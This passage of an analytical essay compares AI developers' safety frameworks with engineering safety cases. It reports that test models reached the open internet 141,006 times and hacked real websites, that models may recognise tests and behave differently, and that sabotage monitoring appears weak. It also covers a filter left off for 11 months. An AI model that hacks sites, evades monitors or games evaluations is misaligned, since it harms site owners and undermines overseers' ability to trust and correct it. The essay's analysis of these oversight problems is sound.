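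The companies disagree about which dangers belong on the list. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls odd (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list five months later.

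OpenAI's risk framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These criteria keep the list of dangers short enough for staff to test a model against every item. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure. A serious danger could therefore be left out because nobody has yet built a test for it.

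Anthropic also limits its August report on sabotage to harm that models cause because of bad aims, leaving out sloppy code and unintentional mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks this is too narrow. He cites a series of failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and argues that most of the harm was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. A railway safety case would not make this distinction, since a signal that wrongly shows green is just as dangerous whether the cause is a mistake or tampering.

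Internal use matters because developers now rely on their own models for research and programming. A model they never release could still sabotage its successors or speed up AI research. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that the company intends to keep for its own use. A report limited to released models would have omitted Model 2, which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for the released Mythos 5.

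The timing is still looser than offshore, where production cannot start until the safety case is accepted. After Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has already assessed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can be in use throughout.

### Benefits and rivals

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The argument for this requirement resembles the one for weighing benefits when approving a medical device. A model that helps to find new drugs may be worth some risk, and requiring a company to state the benefit lets others challenge its reasoning. But the company that sells the model also judges its benefit, whereas a regulator makes that judgment in medicine and a minister makes it in British nuclear power. The people who would suffer from a biological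 attack also cannot refuse the risk, as a patient can refuse treatment.

Anthropic's own success can count among the benefits. When the company relies on a comparison with its rivals, it has to describe the benefits to the world of continuing to operate its models or advance the technology, including its ability to contribute to safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practice, and has more influence if it is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

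Under this reasoning, commercial success counts as a safety benefit. That may be correct, but it could justify almost any profitable release unless the company says in advance what evidence would count against it. It would be evidence for Amodei's theory if rivals adopted a safeguard soon after Anthropic did, and evidence against it if they released models sooner to catch up.

Revenue also affects safety cases through "marginal risk", the risk that one company's model adds to the existing risk from other companies' models. Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. According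 to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the clause reflects growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a biological attack depends on which of them have filters.

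| Models without filters | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 10,000 |
| One | 10 in 10,000 |
| Both | 11 in 10,000 |

If a company removes its filters when its rival has none, it adds only 1 in 10,000 to the probability of an attack. The same is true of the rival, so each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though together they have made an attack 11 times as likely.

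A small marginal risk can still justify an expensive safeguard. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, and preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year amounts to £250,000 of expected annual harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, a British dutyholder would have to keep filters costing up to ten times that, or £2.5 million a year. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase "meaningfully" includes no such figure.

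Anthropic commits to being stricter in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet do so. Neither commitment applies if a competitor has a similarly capable model but cannot make the argument. That may well be the most likely situation, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

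GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin lists the change among Anthropic's retreats from caution. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and points to costly decisions that favored caution, such as strict filters against biological weapons.

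A further example came within weeks, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety. However, the July version of the policy, which was still in force on 2 December, does not oblige the company to continue the pause if a rival pulls ahead.

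Similarly, Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks competing goals instead of weighing them. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

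A fixed order of priorities is easier to check than a balance of benefits, because a tester can set a task that the model can finish only by breaking a rule and see what it does. But Microsoft's draft governs how a model behaves during a task, while the other companies' clauses concern whether to release the model. A fixed order also works best where leaving a task unfinished is harmless. A model that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave some patients with no record in either system. Such a task needs a safe state to return to, such as a complete copy of the old records. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it before it guides development from 2027.

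### Filters with two error rates

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen questions and answers. Like a pressure sensor, a filter can fail in two ways. It can miss a harmful request (a dangerous failure) or block a harmless one (a false shutdown).

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden information, mostly about chemical and biological weapons. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an improved version blocked 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic at much lower computing cost. The second paper measured missed requests differently from the first. People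 paid to attack the improved system found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours.

Better filters can reduce false blocks without obviously missing more dangerous requests, as a third sensor does in a pressure system. But dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests even a good filter blocks are harmless. For example, a filter might miss 4.4 per cent of dangerous requests and block 0.05 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in a million is dangerous, then out of 100 million requests it would stop about 96 dangerous ones, miss about 4 and block about 50,000 harmless ones, which is more than 500 for each dangerous one it stops.

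The 50,000 blocked requests will be spread unevenly, because a biology student is far more likely to trigger a weapons filter than someone asking for a recipe. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Exemptions reduce the harm to legitimate research and retain paying customers, but each one is a bypass that the developer has to track.

The percentage of missed requests is harder to interpret than a pressure sensor's failure rate, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about nine times in ten. In practice the attempts are not independent, and the company may close the account after the first few. A safety case should therefore estimate how often a determined person succeeds, accounting for the chance that the company notices first.

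Filters also have to be running to provide any protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors help to train and assess models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and most presumably used the access only for their work. If one exchange in ten million was dangerous, about 13 dangerous exchanges went unfiltered.

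Nobody noticed the missing filter for 11 months because, like a stuck sensor, it caused no complaints. False blocks annoy users immediately, so a company hears far more about them than about failures to block. Staff could have found the gap within a day if they had tested every route into the model daily with a harmless request that the filter was designed to block. This test would have served the same purpose as the trial stroke on the workshop press.

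Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August report. Its policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company also revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### What an outside reader found the argument to support

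Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about sabotage into eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and carry out harmful acts without leaving visible signs. Three others are that harm from known faults is low, that a severe fault affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that staff would probably limit the harm from most of the remaining faults.

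The report breaks each type of risk into three factors:

expected harm = chance that the fault exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula is sound, but its inputs are mostly judgements. A "very unlikely" hidden fault could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, or a 1 in 50 chance. If the fault would cause 10,000 deaths without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent half of them, the expected harm is 5 deaths at 1 in 1,000 and 100 deaths at 1 in 50.

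METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or to training meant to give the models good aims. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

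The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic made, namely that these models are probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe unnoticed. This is close to the inability argument in the 2024 sketch. The argument gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic would catch a more capable model with bad aims. Anthropic has to argue the narrower claim again for each stronger model, and it already had a somewhat stronger one, Model 2.

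Other evidence suggested that monitoring was weak. According to Mowshowitz, models under test had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

The terms of METR's review limit what it can show. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

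METR had more access when it reviewed a different section, on the danger that AI could automate AI research and make progress too fast to control. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One version of that threshold requires AI progress to run at twice its normal rate. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, reasoning that a steady trend is not a sign of runaway growth. But the company could then depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing this version of the threshold.

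The review of the previous report was harsher. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The report's evidence was mainly a survey of 16 staff.

Outsiders cannot easily check METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This is a real safety concern, since faster rivals may take less care, but a company would also want to hide such information for commercial reasons. The public has to trust METR's judgement that the conclusions still hold.

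### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. For dangers such as weapons development, withdrawal is the safe state, because attackers cannot use a withdrawn model. Withdrawal can still harm people who relied on the model.

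If 100 hospitals used one of the models to check prescriptions, and it caught one serious error a week at each that staff would have missed, losing the model for 19 days would let about 270 errors through. Programmers who used the model to find security flaws would also leave some flaws in place for longer. Anthropic would lose revenue, but much of the harm would fall on patients and other members of the public, who had no part in the decision.

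None of the three frameworks treats this as a safety hazard. They cover catastrophes that a model causes or helps to cause, and missed prescription errors are neither catastrophic nor caused by the model. Anthropic's policy comes closest, since its analysis of marginal risk has to include any benefits of continuing to maintain existing models. That clause gives the company a reason to keep a model running, but does not require it to plan for a sudden stop or estimate who would be hurt.

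Under the test that applies to reactors and trains, the developer can leave ordinary availability out of a safety case limited to catastrophes. The hospital's case must cover availability and show that patients would remain safe if the model suddenly became unavailable. A second model from the same company would have been a poor backup in June, when an order removed two of that company's models at once. Even a second supplier might not have been fully independent, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model.

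The developer could help hospitals prepare for the withdrawal of a model. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which allows time to test a replacement. For an emergency withdrawal, the developer could keep an older, less dangerous model ready and tell hospitals in advance how its results would differ. A developer that lets anyone download its model, however, cannot withdraw the copies.

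### Where the comparison with a power station fails

Nuclear engineers agree that loss of cooling belongs on the list of hazards, even when they disagree about how likely it is. AI companies have different lists and change them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once. Some revision is sensible when a technology changes this fast, but Mowshowitz expects developers to redefine a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should keep the commitments they made in advance, even if doing so has some drawbacks.

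AI developers also have little data on failures. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model stays below the one-in-ten-million yearly limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. No power station has that record either, but its engineers can calculate the chance of an accident from parts they have tested, such as a feed pump that fails to start once in 50 attempts. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and further training can change all of it at once.

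Tests of the whole model are the main substitute, but they have two weaknesses that tests of a pump lack. First, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Anthropic acknowledges in its report. Second, tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based measures of research ability can no longer distinguish between its strongest models, so its judgement of that risk now rests on weaker evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related objection that OpenAI's sections on safeguards do not set a level of confidence that the evidence has to reach.

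An AI developer usually accepts its own safety case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report and any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors, are told afterwards, and their approval is necessary only if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision. The trust can demand an outside review, but had not done so for the August report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR depends on the companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

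Governments have so far asked mainly for information. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models but need not wait for its approval. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Lawfare analysis argues that, after the events of that month, the arrangement is a licensing system in practice. If so, it lacks the published standard that makes a safety case useful to a dutyholder. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so developers cannot see what a safety case would have to show, and the public cannot tell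 whether safety, trade or politics decided the outcome.
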